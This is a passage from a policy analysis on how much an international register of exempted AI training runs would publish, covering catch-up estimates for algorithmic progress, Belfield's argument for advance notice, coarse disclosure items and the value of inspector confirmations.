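The value of knowing about a more efficient method depends on how soon rivals would have caught up anyway. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that it halved every 8.4 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers match capabilities that others have already reached.

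| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time to make up a fourfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 17 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 12 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 7 months (range 24 to 4) |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4 months |

These estimates are all uncertain, partly because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The higher ones may also include gains from training on the outputs of stronger models. All of them cover a period without a halt, so a lead would probably last longer if restrictions on research worked.

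Knowing that a fourfold gain is possible is less useful than knowing how to achieve it, but it still gives a rival a reason to look for the method or hire the people who found it. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, since the rival still has to train its own model. Under a halt, the rival would also need an exemption for a run above the limit. A register that published compute but not methods would therefore save rivals a few months at most.

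### Belfield's case for publishing more

Belfield mainly argues that advance notice would help people prepare for powerful models, a purpose that a register designed only to expose abuse could overlook. Governments and the public have often learned of a powerful model only when its developer announced it. If they knew when a training run was expected to end and how capable the model was expected to be, testers could reserve staff, cyber agencies and police could prepare for misuse, and schools and job centres could plan for the effects. Belfield also thinks advance warning would make panicked, badly designed restrictions less likely.

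Belfield adds that the paperwork would be a small part of the cost of a run, because companies already hold the information. Publishing it should not breach competition law, though a private exchange between competitors might. But Belfield leaves open whether to publish dates, compute or data, saying that governments and companies must weigh the benefits against the commercial harm.

For an exempted run, that balance favours publishing most of what the public needs to prepare. The start date, latest end date, ceiling and purpose are already worth publishing because they expose abuse. The public's need to prepare doesn't justify publishing architecture or code, because knowing how a model's layers are arranged wouldn't help a job centre plan.

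Whether to publish expected capability is harder to decide. The forecast for a model like Alder's would be "below threshold" in every risk area, so it would give no warning. But if a safety institute planned to train a general model with dangerous abilities, a forecast would give other governments time to prepare. The authority could include the forecast in the statement of purpose for such runs, and outsiders could later compare it with the test results.

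### Coarser forms that outsiders can still use

For most technical items, outsiders need to know only whether the developer kept to the conditions. The register can publish that answer and leave the details in the confidential file:

| Item | What to publish | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types, from a fixed list | Abilities that these types cannot explain |
| Model size | Inspector's confirmation that size, data and compute agree | The parameters, if the developer releases them |
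| Architecture | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Methods and code | Inspector's confirmation that the developer used only approved methods | An employee or a later inspection |
| Chip inventory | Chips assigned to the run, and inspector's confirmation that the rest of the site did no undeclared training | Electricity records or other tenants |
| Security | Inspector's confirmation that the site met a named standard | A theft or break-in |

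The list of data types should have a box for outputs of other AI models. Otherwise, a medical developer that trained on a general model's answers would tick "text" and hide where many of its model's abilities came from.

Confirmations are useful only if the inspector would refuse to confirm a false claim. Suppose a run has a 5 per cent chance of being abusive, and inspectors would confirm every compliant run. If a friendly inspector would also confirm 95 per cent of abusive runs, a confirmation lowers the chance of abuse only to 4.8 per cent. If an inspector from a rival state would confirm 30 per cent of them, a confirmation lowers the chance to 1.6 per cent. The register should therefore name the inspector's country for each of these confirmations, as it does for compute.

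The confidential file can leak too. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. The draft treaty would have states send the technical body all the training code and data for each run. To reduce the damage from a theft, an authority could have inspectors examine the most sensitive code at the developer's premises. They could then keep only the code's cryptographic fingerprint for any later dispute.
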